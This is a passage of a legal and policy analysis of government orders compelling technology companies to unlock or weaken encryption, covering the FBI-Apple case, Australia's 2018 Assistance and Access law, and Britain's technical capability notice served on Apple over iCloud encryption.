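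Apple took this offer as a threat and called the security implications "catastrophic". The offer followed from the way the government measured burden. If burden means the hours that a company's staff must work, handing over a key is far less burdensome than writing an operating system. But it exposes more customers, because Pym's order covered one phone, while the holder of the signing key and the source code could make software for every iPhone that trusted the key. Two pages later in the same brief, the government called the code and the signature "the keys to the kingdom", and cited Apple's success in guarding them as proof that it could guard the new software too.

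The brief was also inconsistent about whether handing over the key and the code would work. To argue that the FBI needed Apple's help, the government quoted Neuenschwander's opinion that outsiders would not know enough about Apple's software to change it effectively, even with the keys and the code. If he was right, the FBI would still have needed Apple's engineers after taking the key.

The Lavabit ruling also gave the threat little legal force, since it had left the government's right to the keys undecided and concerned TLS keys, not a signing key. The footnote is still important evidence that the Justice Department regarded compelled signing and key surrender as alternatives, and was prepared to mention key surrender while arguing for compelled signing.

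### Judge Orenstein's refusal in New York

Thirteen days after Pym's order, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, refused a similar request from prosecutors in Brooklyn. They had applied on 8 October 2015 for an order requiring Apple to open a drug suspect's iPhone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case file, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. The phone ran an older operating system, iOS 7, and Apple could extract data from such phones without the passcode and without writing new software. Orenstein doubted that he had the power to order this and asked for Apple's views before deciding.

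Orenstein ruled for Apple on 29 February 2016. The All Writs Act allows only orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", and he treated this as a separate requirement that the government had to meet before he considered the three factors from 1977. He held that an order fails this requirement if Congress has considered giving the government the power it seeks and has chosen not to. Otherwise, he reasoned, courts could grant officials powers that Congress had withheld, which would upset the constitutional division between courts and Congress. He also considered the three factors and found that none justified the order.

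The U.S. Department of Justice told Pym that Orenstein had made several errors. It argued that the 1977 test had replaced any separate test based on the wording of the Act. It also said he had failed to mention *Mountain Bell*, or a 1966 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a use of the Act although Congress had not passed bills granting the same power. The 1966 decision is a real problem for his reasoning, which relied heavily on what Congress had not done. His ruling did not bind Pym or any other judge. But he had refused a much less demanding request than the one in California, so Pym would have had to reject most of his reasoning to keep her own order.

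The government asked a district judge to overrule him. In April 2016, before the judge ruled, someone gave investigators the passcode, and prosecutors withdrew the application.

### An outside firm opens the phone

On 21 March, the day before the hearing in California, prosecutors asked Pym to postpone it because an "outside party" had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later they reported that the method had worked, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 29 March Pym cancelled her February order in a one-page ruling and denied both sides' motions as moot, meaning that nothing was left to decide (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the outside party was Azimuth Security, an Australian company that finds and sells ways into devices.

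The Justice Department's inspector general later investigated whether the FBI had misled Congress and the court when it said it could not open the phone. His March 2018 report cleared the officials, finding no evidence that the FBI had a working method when it made those statements. But he also found that the FBI had not looked very hard for one. The unit in charge of the phone had not properly consulted another FBI unit, which worked with outside suppliers of hacking tools. The head of that second unit did not learn that his help was needed until around 11 February, five days before prosecutors went to court. He knew of a supplier that was already about 90% of the way to a solution, and asked it to make the work a priority.

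Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, also told the inspectors she had come to suspect that the head of the first unit was hoping for a court ruling against Apple and so did not want a technical solution. The inspector general did not establish that the unit head had hidden one, but the findings still weaken the government's argument that the order was necessary. Prosecutors had told Pym that no other means was "known to either the government or Apple", which was accurate but depended on how many people the FBI had asked. Neither the judge nor Apple had any way to check this.

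### Orders against single customers of Hushmail and Tutanota

Courts in other countries have made email companies produce a single customer's messages in readable form. People often cite two of these cases, neither of which involved a signing key, as examples of forced changes to a service, but only one of the orders is known to have required a change.

Hushmail, a Canadian company, offered encrypted email in two versions. One used a small program to encrypt messages inside the customer's browser. The other encrypted them on Hushmail's server, which received the customer's passphrase. In 2007 American investigators pursuing steroid dealers used a legal assistance treaty to obtain a Canadian court order, and Hushmail handed over 12 CDs of email from three accounts. Wired reported the case that November. Hushmail's chief technology officer, Brian Smith, would not discuss it, but he acknowledged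 that the server version allowed the company to capture a passphrase. He also said that the browser version gave little extra protection to a customer targeted by the authorities, since Hushmail supplied that program too and could send one person an altered copy.

The American court papers record what Hushmail delivered, but not how it unlocked the messages or whether the Canadian court told it to change anything. The court may have only ordered Hushmail to produce email and left it to work out the method.

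The order against Tutanota, a German email provider, was more explicit. In 2020 the regional court in Cologne required it to build a monitoring function for one mailbox, which someone had used to blackmail a car parts supplier. Tutanota encrypts ordinary incoming mail when it arrives, so that it cannot read the stored copy. The new function had to copy the suspect's messages for the police before they were encrypted. The function could not decrypt mail already in the mailbox or messages that the sender had end-to-end encrypted.

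Like Apple, Tutanota was ordered to write software it did not want to write, for use against one person. But this software was easier to confine because it ran on the company's own servers and no customer's device had to accept it. Tutanota appealed, but the appeal did not suspend the order, so the company had to start building the function before the appeal was decided.

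## Australia's 2018 law: requests, notices and the ban on systemic weakness

Australia wrote a new law to compel assistance from technology vendors, the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018, often shortened to TOLA. American prosecutors had pursued Lavabit and Apple with statutes that mention neither encryption keys nor signatures. Australia's House of Representatives passed TOLA on 6 December 2018, along with 167 amendments that the government had introduced the same day.

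The powers to demand help from companies are in Part 15 of the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Telecommunications Act 1997* (1997), described here as in force in March 2025. They apply to "designated communications providers", which covers fifteen categories of business. These include anyone who runs an online service with at least one user in Australia, as well as companies that write software for such a service or make phones or phone parts for the Australian market. Apple is plainly covered, but it is harder to say whether AI chipmakers are.

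### The three instruments

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The head of a police force or other interception agency, or of one of three intelligence agencies: ASIO (domestic security), ASIS (foreign intelligence) and ASD (signals intelligence) | The head of an interception agency or of ASIO | The Attorney-General, when the head of an interception agency or ASIO asks for it |
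| Who else must approve it | Nobody | The federal police commissioner, if a state or territory agency issues it | The communications minister |
| What it can cover | Giving help, or preparing to give it | Help the vendor is already able to give | Giving help, or building the ability to give it |
| Consultation beforehand | None needed, since the vendor can refuse | Required, except in urgent cases | At least 28 days, with exceptions such as urgency |
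| How long it can last | Until the date it sets, or 90 days if it sets none | Up to 12 months, longer if the vendor agrees | Up to 12 months, longer if the vendor agrees |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |

Police can use these powers only to enforce laws against offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, including foreign offences. ASIO can use them to protect national security. Whoever issues a request or notice must believe that it is reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. A request or notice does not replace a warrant. If police need a warrant to read a suspect's messages, they must still get one, and the notice then requires the vendor to help them carry it out.

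Notices can require only the kinds of help listed in the Act, which include removing encryption or other protection that the vendor applied, providing technical information, installing software, modifying a service, helping to develop a technology, and concealing a covert operation. Voluntary requests can go beyond the list. A single agency head can request that a vendor build something new, but two ministers must approve a notice that compels the vendor to do so.

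The Australian technical capability notice is a limited capability order. It cannot make a vendor build the ability to remove encryption or any other electronic protection, build a wiretapping capability, or keep customers' browsing histories.

Before the Attorney-General issues a capability notice, the vendor can ask for an independent assessment. A retired judge and a technical expert with a security clearance examine the proposed notice. They must give most weight to whether it breaks the Act's ban on systemic weaknesses. The Attorney-General must consider their report but can issue the notice anyway.

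A vendor that receives an assistance notice has no right to such an assessment, but it can complain to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security if the notice came from ASIO, or to an ombudsman or state inspector if it came from police. These officials can inspect an agency's records and report their findings.

Vendors can also seek judicial review of any decision to compel assistance, according to the official annual report for 2024–25, the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 and Part 15 of the Telecommunications* (2026). However, the *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Bill 2018* (2018) exempted Part 15 decisions from the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, the usual statute for challenging federal officials. A vendor must therefore rely on the courts' general power to overturn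 unlawful decisions, without the right to written reasons that the 1977 statute gives.

### Fines, costs and secrecy

A company that defies either kind of notice faces a maximum penalty of 47,619 "penalty units", which rise in value with inflation. The maximum was about A$10 million in 2018 and A$15.7 million in March 2025. Apple takes in more than that in an hour, so a company of its size could treat the fine as a business expense, but a court can also issue an injunction, which is harder to treat that way. Telephone and internet carriers have a separate penalty scheme.

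A vendor must comply only to the extent that it is "capable of doing so". It also has a defence if the notice requires an act in a foreign country that would break that country's law. Vendors should normally neither profit from helping nor bear the reasonable costs, and an arbitrator can settle the terms if the two sides disagree. The issuer can set these cost rules aside in the public interest. Customers cannot sue a vendor for what it does to comply.

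A vendor, employee or contractor who reveals a request or notice can go to prison for five years, even if the vendor helped voluntarily. The ban also covers the "non-existence" of a notice, so a company that publicly denies having received one may be taking a risk. The law makes exceptions for legal advice, court proceedings and complaints to the oversight bodies. A vendor may also publish how many of each type of request or notice it received over a period of at least six months, but not which agencies sent them. To say more about a notice, it needs permission from whoever issued it. Apple published Magistrate Judge Pym's order, but an Australian company that published a notice without permission would be committing a crime.

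### What counts as a systemic weakness

The government may not use any of the three instruments to ask or require a vendor to build a systemic weakness into a form of electronic protection, or to stop the vendor from fixing one. A request or notice has no effect to the extent that it would do so. The Act defines a systemic weakness as "a weakness that affects a whole class of technology". The definition excludes any weakness "selectively introduced to one or more target technologies" connected with a particular person, even if nobody can identify that person. A parallel definition covers a "systemic vulnerability".

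A target technology can be a suspect's phone, the software on it, one update to that software, or an online service "so far as" the suspect uses it. Even a targeted weakness breaks the ban if it is likely to jeopardise the security of other people's information. A weakness does this if it creates a "material risk" that an "unauthorised third party" could access information that would otherwise be secure.

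The ban also covers building a new decryption capability and doing anything that would make "systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective". The Department of Home Affairs cites these clauses as safeguards for the broader security of vendors' systems, but Access Now (2020), a digital rights group, called the law "an infamous example of legislation undermining encryption".

Much of the dispute comes from the wording of the definition. The Act does not explain how large a "whole class of technology" is. A weakness in every iPhone of one model would be systemic if the class is that model, but might not be if the class is all smartphones. The exception for targets is also loose, since it covers technology that a person is merely "likely" to use, "directly or indirectly". The material-risk clause limits the effect of a broad reading, because a weakness that actually exposed other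 customers would usually fail it. But the official who wants the help first judges whether a risk is material, and for an assistance notice no independent expert has to check that judgement.

### A demand for the main signing key

The Act does not mention keys. If Australian police wanted a copy of the signing key that every phone of a popular make trusts, they would first have to fit the demand into the Act's list of permitted help, perhaps as "technical information".

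The ban on systemic weaknesses would be a bigger obstacle. It extends to actions that make a systemic method of authentication less effective. Handing over the key is such an action, because once somebody else holds it, a valid signature no longer proves that the vendor made the software. The ban would apply even if the police argued that copying a key builds nothing into any phone. Promising to use the key on only one suspect's phone would not make the weakness selective, because the key works on all the phones and a second copy gives thieves another place to steal it from.

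A notice demanding the main signing key, or a voluntary request for it, would therefore almost certainly have no effect. Lavabit's shared TLS keys would probably have been protected for the same reason.

### A demand to sign software for one phone

If the police have written software for a suspect's phone and want the vendor to sign it for that device number alone, as in the Apple case, an assistance notice should be enough, because the vendor can already sign software. No minister has to approve such a notice. The Act lists a single update for one person's device among the target technologies. To resist the notice, the vendor would have to show a material risk to other people's information. It could point to a possible flaw in the device check or to intruders in its signing system, but theft of the signed file alone would not expose anyone else.

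Apple's best argument in 2016 was that more orders would follow. That argument would count for little under Australia's material-risk test, which covers the danger of access by an "unauthorised third party". Police who return with another warrant are not such a party, so the test does not limit how many phones the authorities may open.

The vendor might also argue that the software is a "new decryption capability", which the ban covers. This is less convincing if the software only removes the limits on guessing a passcode, since it decrypts nothing by itself. Parliament also added the clause on decryption capabilities "for the avoidance of doubt", so a court might apply it only to capabilities that work on a whole class of devices.

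A vendor would be in a stronger position if the police wanted the file disguised as a routine update, because the power to require concealment does not extend to false or misleading statements. A misleading description of the update would be such a statement. A signature alone may not be, if it asserts only that the vendor controlled the code.

Pym's order went further than this example because Apple had to write the software as well as sign it. In Australia, making Apple write it would take a capability notice, which cannot make a vendor build a way to remove electronic protection. Under the Act, electronic protection includes authentication, and a limit on passcode guesses is part of how a phone authenticates its owner, so the order would probably have failed there. Australian police could still make Apple sign the same software if they wrote it themselves. Writing it without Apple's source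 code would be difficult, but they could try to demand the code as technical information.

### What the official counts show

The government must publish yearly figures on how police and other interception agencies use these powers. The table's figures for the first two years come from iTnews' *Law enforcement used encryption-busting laws 11 times last year*, and the rest come from InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance* and the Department of Home Affairs.

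| Year to 30 June | Assistance requests | Assistance notices | Capability notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 (from December) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019–20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022–23 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023–24 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

Police issued one assistance notice in the two years missing from the table, which New South Wales officers used in a murder investigation in 2020–21. The Australian Federal Police issued the two notices in 2023–24 and did not disclose who received them or why. Police have reported three compulsory notices in almost seven years, compared with more than 200 voluntary requests.

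New South Wales Police made 43 of the 58 requests in 2024–25. Across all forces, 23 requests concerned homicide and related offences and 11 concerned illegal drugs. Two concerned terrorism, the first such requests in the published figures, although the government had cited the risk of an attack over the summer of 2018–19 to justify rushing the law through parliament.

These counts exclude requests and notices from the intelligence agencies, as iTnews pointed out. The Act requires the annual report to count a capability notice only if it was meant to make a vendor able to help an interception agency, so a notice that served ASIO alone would not have to appear. The 2018 bill required ASIO to count its requests in its own annual report.

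The figures also do not describe what vendors did. One request can cover several tasks, and a request to explain a file format counts the same as a request to sign altered software. The reports do not show how many vendors refused, how many customers were affected, or whether any request involved a key. In 2019–20 the federal police made two requests intended for use "against all serious offences as the need arose", but revoked them before getting any help. Each would have counted as one request however often the police used it.

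### Why there have been so few notices

The generous explanation is that officials are showing restraint. The law requires them to consider whether another kind of help would intrude less on people of no interest to them, and a voluntary request is the obvious first step. Many companies are willing to help in a murder case, especially when the Act protects them from lawsuits by their customers.

The other explanation is that vendors agree to requests to avoid compulsory notices. Agencies must tell a vendor that it may refuse a request, but its lawyers know that a notice could follow. Agreeing early lets the vendor negotiate what it will do. On this view, much of the "voluntary" help is not entirely voluntary, and the count of three notices greatly understates the effect of compulsion.

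Both explanations fit the published numbers, and each is probably true of some companies. But neither explains what Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, described in September 2024. InnovationAus reported that technology companies had left requests for access to communications unanswered, and that he was considering using his powers to make encrypted messaging companies unlock chats. If a vendor cannot read its customers' messages, an assistance notice is useless, and a capability notice cannot make it build a way to decrypt them. Some of the low use may therefore reflect the limits of the law. The published figures do not show how much, because they exclude refusals and ASIO's own demands.

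### The reviews and what became of them

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) examined the bill in 2018 and reviewed the law in 2019. Its members could not agree on changes, according to iTnews' *Australia's anti-encryption laws stay unchanged*, so they planned another review and brought forward one by the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), an official who examines Australia's security laws. In December 2019, according to the law firm Holding Redlich, the opposition Labor Party introduced a bill to add amendments that the committee had proposed in 2018 but parliament had left out.

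In *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)* (2020), the Monitor found the powers largely necessary, but proportionate only if parliament changed who approves the compulsory notices. He proposed moving that decision from agency heads and the Attorney-General to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. A new Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a retired judge with access to technical advice, would help the tribunal decide and would monitor how agencies used the law. The tribunal could then rule independently on whether a demand created a systemic weakness. The Monitor also proposed amending the definition of that term, but leaving voluntary requests almost unchanged.

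The government argued that the existing checks were enough because notices give agencies only technical access, and a separate warrant authorises them to obtain the content. The INSLM did not accept that this distinction removed the need for independent approval, because the effects of technical changes can be wide and hard to foresee. He seems right. A judge who approves a warrant for one suspect's messages considers whether the police should read them, but the danger to other customers depends on how the vendor makes the messages readable, which the notice covers.

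When the Attorney-General tabled the Monitor's report, he said that the government would not respond until the committee had finished its own review. *Review of the amendments made by the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment* (2021), which the committee published in December 2021, made 29 recommendations and supported keeping the powers with more safeguards and oversight. The committee's chair, James Paterson, said in its announcement, *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime*, that "some of the worst fears held by industry" had not come true. By then police had reported only one compulsory notice, so there was little experience to judge the compulsory powers by.

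Labor won office in 2022, but the Monitor's central recommendation had not become law by March 2025. Agency heads could still issue assistance notices, and the Attorney-General could still issue capability notices with another minister's approval. The definition of a systemic weakness kept its exception for selective targeting. Parliament had made one change the Monitor wanted, though, by adding anti-corruption commissions to the agencies that can use Part 15. But the Department of Home Affairs' report for 2024–25 describes the powers as available only to police forces, the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission and the intelligence agencies.

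The similarly named Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025 concerns different statutes, which cover interception, surveillance devices and criminal investigations. The PJCIS (2025) recommended in October that parliament pass it without changes.

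## Britain's technical capability notices and the orders served on Apple

Britain's technical capability notice goes further than the Australian one because it can require a company to be able to remove its own encryption. In February 2025, newspapers reported that the government had given Apple such a notice, aimed at files in its iCloud storage service. The government refused to say whether this was true, until a tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that Apple had received a notice. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful.

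### What a notice can require

Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016) lets a minister, in practice the Home Secretary, give a technical capability notice to a telecommunications operator if she considers it necessary for ensuring the operator can help with later surveillance, and proportionate to that aim. The government's guidance, *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025), applies the definition of an operator to web-based email, messaging apps and cloud services, and in some cases to hotels and airport lounges that give guests a connection. The operator must have some link to Britain, such as customers there. It is less certain whether a company that only designs chips would qualify.

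The minister can impose only obligations that appear in regulations. The list in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* (2018) includes the ability to:

- intercept a customer's communications and deliver them within one working day of receiving a warrant;
- intercept one in every 10,000 of the service's British customers at the same time, which for a service with 20 million of them means 2,000 people;
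- remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of" the operator, where this is reasonably practicable;
- enable officials to interfere with equipment, which in plain terms means hacking a device.

The operator may also have to tell the government about planned changes to its service. Instead of removing protection itself, it can let the officials who hold the warrant remove it. It could do that by giving them a key, so the regulations allow something close to key surrender, although they do not mention keys.

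The phrase "by or on behalf of" excludes encryption that a customer adds with somebody else's software. It is harder to apply when, as in Apple's case, the company writes the encryption software but the customer's device runs it and keeps the keys. The government can argue that Apple applied the encryption because Apple designed and supplied it, and Apple can answer that customers applied it by switching it on. The government's reading seems more natural, since the customer does little more than choose to use the encryption. But Apple could still argue that removing the protection is not "reasonably practicable" because Apple doesn't have the keys.

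### The notice and the warrant

A notice makes sure that a company can comply with a warrant, but does not itself allow anybody to read a customer's data. Officials need a separate warrant for that, or an authorisation if they want only communications data, such as who contacted whom and when. As in Australia, a notice can affect customers whom no warrant names.

Under the Act, an operator that receives a warrant normally has to take only the steps that are reasonably practicable. If it has also received a notice, those steps include everything that would have been practicable had it obeyed the notice, according to a copy of the Act published by the research project GUARDINT. A company that ignored a notice and kept running a service it could not decrypt would therefore have no defence if it then received a warrant.

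### Approval, objections and the gag

Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and consider the likely number of users, the cost and the technical feasibility. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve her decision. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act, which contains these rules, requires the commissioner to apply the principles of judicial review when reviewing whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. Under those principles, a judge asks whether the minister could lawfully and reasonably reach her conclusion, rather than simply making the decision afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, to decide instead.

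A company that objects to a notice can refer it back to the minister for review. The minister must consult a Technical Advisory Board, which considers the technical requirements and the cost, and a Judicial Commissioner, who considers proportionality. The minister then needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval to confirm or vary the notice. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can therefore stop a notice, which Australia's independent assessors cannot do.

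Neither the company nor anyone who works for it may reveal the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission. The British government enforces this rule through civil proceedings, by asking a court for an injunction, whereas people who break Australia's gag can face prison.

Under the Act, a minister can give a notice to a company abroad and require it to act abroad. However, the minister can take a company outside Britain to court only over notices that relate to interception or communications data, not those that relate only to hacking into devices.

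This gap could matter for signing keys. Privacy International, a London campaign group, warned in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that a notice could require a company to send "false security updates", which would be compelled signing. If the notice relied on the hacking powers alone, the minister could give it to a foreign vendor but could not ask a British court to enforce it abroad.

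### What the 2024 amendments added

Parliament strengthened the system with the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. The government told Parliament that the Act was designed to uphold national security and keep investigators' powers effective against the most serious crimes (Hansard, 2025). Some of the changes favour companies. For example, a notice now lapses after two years unless the minister renews it with a Judicial Commissioner's approval. Two other changes restrict what companies can do with their own products.

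The first is a standstill during reviews. A company that refers a notice back still does not have to obey the disputed part until the review ends. Meanwhile, it must not change the affected services in any way that would have a "negative effect" on its ability to help with a warrant, so a company about to introduce stronger encryption would have to wait. The regulations *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025) limit the review to 180 days, which the minister can extend only if the company and a Judicial Commissioner agree.

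The second is the notification notice, a new instrument that requires a company that has helped with warrants, authorisations or notices to tell the minister about specified changes a reasonable time before making them. The 2025 regulations cover changes that would have a "material effect" on the company's ability to help, such as closing a service or losing the ability to provide the content of messages. They exempt services with no more than 10,000 users, as well as bug fixes that leave the software's intended functions unchanged. A notification notice does not need a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and it carries its own ban on disclosure.

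A notification notice gives the minister time to prepare a technical capability notice, though it does not let her forbid anything. If the company then refers the technical capability notice back, the standstill begins. By using the two powers in turn, the government could secretly keep a company from launching a new form of encryption.

ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, asked the government in its *Comments to UK Home Office Codes of Practice* (2025) to limit notification notices to changes that "demonstrably and significantly" affect lawful access, and to narrow the meaning of "negative effect". The regulations partly met the first request with their test of material effect. The Act still sets no threshold for the standstill and has no exemption for bug fixes, although a fix would breach the standstill only if it reduced the company's own ability to help.

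### The first notice and the withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection

Apple encrypts customers' files in standard iCloud storage but keeps the keys in its data centres, so it can supply readable data when it receives a warrant. The FBI got its old backups of Syed Rizwan Farook's iPhone from this storage. Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting that keeps the keys for most data, including backups, photos, notes and stored files, only on the customer's devices. Apple still holds the keys for iCloud mail, contacts and calendars, as *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains.

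The Washington Post reported on 7 February 2025 that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice in January. According to the summary in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), an early ruling in the litigation, the article described a demand for a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, with no known precedent in major democracies. The reporter expected Apple to stop offering encrypted storage in Britain, but noted that this would not satisfy the demand for access in other countries. The Times then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the story.

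Later that month Apple stopped offering ADP to new customers in Britain. It told existing users that they would be given time to turn the feature off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. ADP stayed available everywhere else. Apple did not say why it had acted, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that if the reason was a notice, the gag would have prevented Apple from saying so. Apple said only that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would.

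Reporters have disagreed about whether Apple complied by withdrawing the feature. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, wrote that Apple appeared to have "effectively complied", whereas Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* described Apple as withdrawing the feature rather than complying. Apple kept the keys for new British customers, so it could answer warrants for their data, but it changed nothing for customers abroad. If the notice applied worldwide, Apple had not complied with most of it.

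British customers who already used ADP are harder for Apple to deal with because it does not have their keys. If they do not turn the feature off, Apple can lock them out of iCloud, or it can write and sign software that copies the keys from their devices to its servers. A capability order that concerns only stored data can therefore lead Apple to use its signing key.

### The attempt to keep the case secret

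Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for complaints about surveillance. On 28 February 2025 the Home Secretary asked for an order keeping secret the existence of the claim, its subject and the names of the parties. On 5 March she asked the tribunal not to list the hearing publicly. The judges refused, because a hearing that nobody knew about would be "a truly extraordinary step". They listed the hearing without naming the parties and held it in private on 14 March.

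Her argument relied on a long-standing policy to "neither confirm nor deny" individual notices. The policy works only if officials apply it consistently. If they denied some notices, people would take a refusal to comment on others as confirmation, and criminals could work out which services to avoid.

Singh and Johnson ruled against the Home Secretary on 7 April 2025. They considered themselves bound to accept her view of the danger to national security unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. Even by that standard, they did not accept that publishing the "bare details" of the case would do damage, and they gave their reasons only in a private judgment. The public learned that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over her power to give technical capability notices, but the judges would not say whether the press reports were accurate.

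The day before the March hearing, Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals filed complaints of their own. In July 2025, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal told the government to agree a set of "assumed facts" with Apple. These would have let the judges test the law in public over seven days in early 2026 without anyone confirming that a notice existed. The tribunal refused WhatsApp's application to join the case.

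### American pressure and a narrower notice

The US government had meanwhile objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress on 25 February 2025 that forcing Apple to create a backdoor to Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. She also ordered a legal review. President Trump met the British Prime Minister two days later and afterwards told The Spectator, a British magazine, "We told them you can't do this". He compared the demand to something one hears about with China.

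In July the Financial Times quoted a British official as saying the Home Office would "basically" have to back down. Gabbard announced on 19 August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor that would have given access to "the protected encrypted data of American citizens".

On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had given Apple a new order in September, this time for British users' data. Gabbard had spoken only of Americans, so the report does not contradict her. The 2016 Act allows a minister who has revoked a notice to give the same company another. The newspaper also quoted senior British figures who said that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order.

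If these reports are right, diplomacy got customers outside Britain excluded from the demand in about six months, which litigation had not done. Apple benefited from having a powerful home government whose citizens were affected, and that government apparently lost interest once the demand covered only British users.

The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because of a change of circumstances that it did not describe. Apple told Computer Weekly that it was "gravely disappointed" that British customers could not have ADP. The campaign groups' case continued, with a hearing set for December 2026. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. It was directed at the narrower notice, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. The parties agreed that a December hearing was no longer practical.

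### The judgment of 19 November 2026

The tribunal first had to decide how much of the two cases it could hear in public. At a hearing on 17 September 2026, the Home Secretary argued that even confirming the existence of a notice would harm national security. The judges heard some of the arguments in public, some without the campaign groups, and some without either the groups or Apple. A barrister appointed by the tribunal argued on behalf of the excluded parties.

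*Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), a case note by lawyers on the Administrative Court Blog, describes the government's evidence. The government's witness said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice. The Home Office had investigated the newspaper reports and found no government source, but gave no details of its inquiries. It also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures, which it had resisted just as firmly, had caused harm.

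Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges, rejected the argument and confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. They reached this result in several steps, which Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reported:

- Officials really had briefed The Times and the Financial Times, and ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised them to do so.
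- The government had also let Apple brief senior US officials, which was a further clear departure from its policy.
- "Anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice, and Google's chatbot would give the answer to anyone who asked.

Official confirmation would therefore add nothing important to what hostile states or criminals already knew. The finding about authorised briefings was an inference, since no official had admitted to one. It is reasonable because several articles over eight months cited government sources, and the Home Office would not explain how it had looked for those sources.

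Two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, had written to the tribunal about the American briefings. According to their letter, the British government had let Apple speak to the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

The ruling will help few other companies. The government lost because it had not kept to its own policy of neither confirming nor denying notices, and a company whose notice never reaches the newspapers could not use that argument. The judges did not say that the policy is wrong in general. Martin also noted a passage from the April 2025 judgment, repeated in November, saying that the government can settle or withdraw from a case if it would rather not depart from its policy.

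There is a broader argument against the secrecy, which the judges did not need to accept. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer quoted by Martin, said that a notice capable of removing encryption from millions of people is unlike a live operation and does not deserve the same protection. In 2018, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote that the details of any such access scheme would probably become public. They did not expect criminals simply to switch services when that happened. If they were right, keeping a notice's existence secret protects much less than the Home Office has claimed.

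### What is official about the notice

The judges agreed with the government that publishing all of the notice's content and both sides' evidence would damage national security. They said some details might still be safe to release, but put off deciding until the parties have exchanged evidence. Much of what people say about the notice therefore still comes from the press.

| Statement | Who stands behind it |
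|---|---|
| The Home Secretary has given Apple a technical capability notice | The tribunal, in November 2026 |
| The notice requires Apple to "maintain the ability" to help police and intelligence agencies | A government spokesperson, after the judgment |
| Apple must be able to provide users' data in decrypted form | Press reports, which the tribunal summarised but did not confirm |
| A first notice, in January 2025, covered users worldwide | Press reports |
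| Britain dropped its demand for Americans' data | Gabbard; the British government has not confirmed it |
| A second notice, in September 2025, covers only British users | Press reports |
| New customers in Britain cannot turn on ADP | Apple |
| Apple withdrew ADP because of a notice | An inference from the timing; Apple has never given its reason |

The last inference is strong because Apple withdrew the feature in only one country, within weeks of the first reports. The number of notices is less certain. The tribunal confirmed "a" notice, and the change of circumstances that ended Apple's first claim is consistent with the press account of a replacement notice but does not prove it.

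### The arguments still to come

After the judgment, the government said in a statement to The Record that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals must not be able to operate beyond the reach of the law. It argued that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world should be no different. It said the powers have strict safeguards and the government "never has direct access" to a company's systems or data. It also said that Apple has helped the authorities for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Such decisions, it said, belong to elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

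The claim that Apple need only maintain an ability is true for customers with standard protection but misleading for those who use ADP, because Apple lost the ability to read most of their data when they turned the feature on. Apple would have to regain that ability or stop customers from turning on ADP in future. The government has a stronger argument about who should decide, since Apple's choices also affect criminal investigations and voters cannot remove its directors. But voters could hardly judge the government's decision while ministers refused to admit that they had made it.

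Apple has five grounds of challenge, and Stanciuc reported that the tribunal can decide the first two entirely in public. One concerns whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom. Section 253 looks difficult for Apple here because it expressly allows a notice to require action abroad. Apple would have to show that a power to direct a company's conduct in another country does not include a power to make it intercept messages there.

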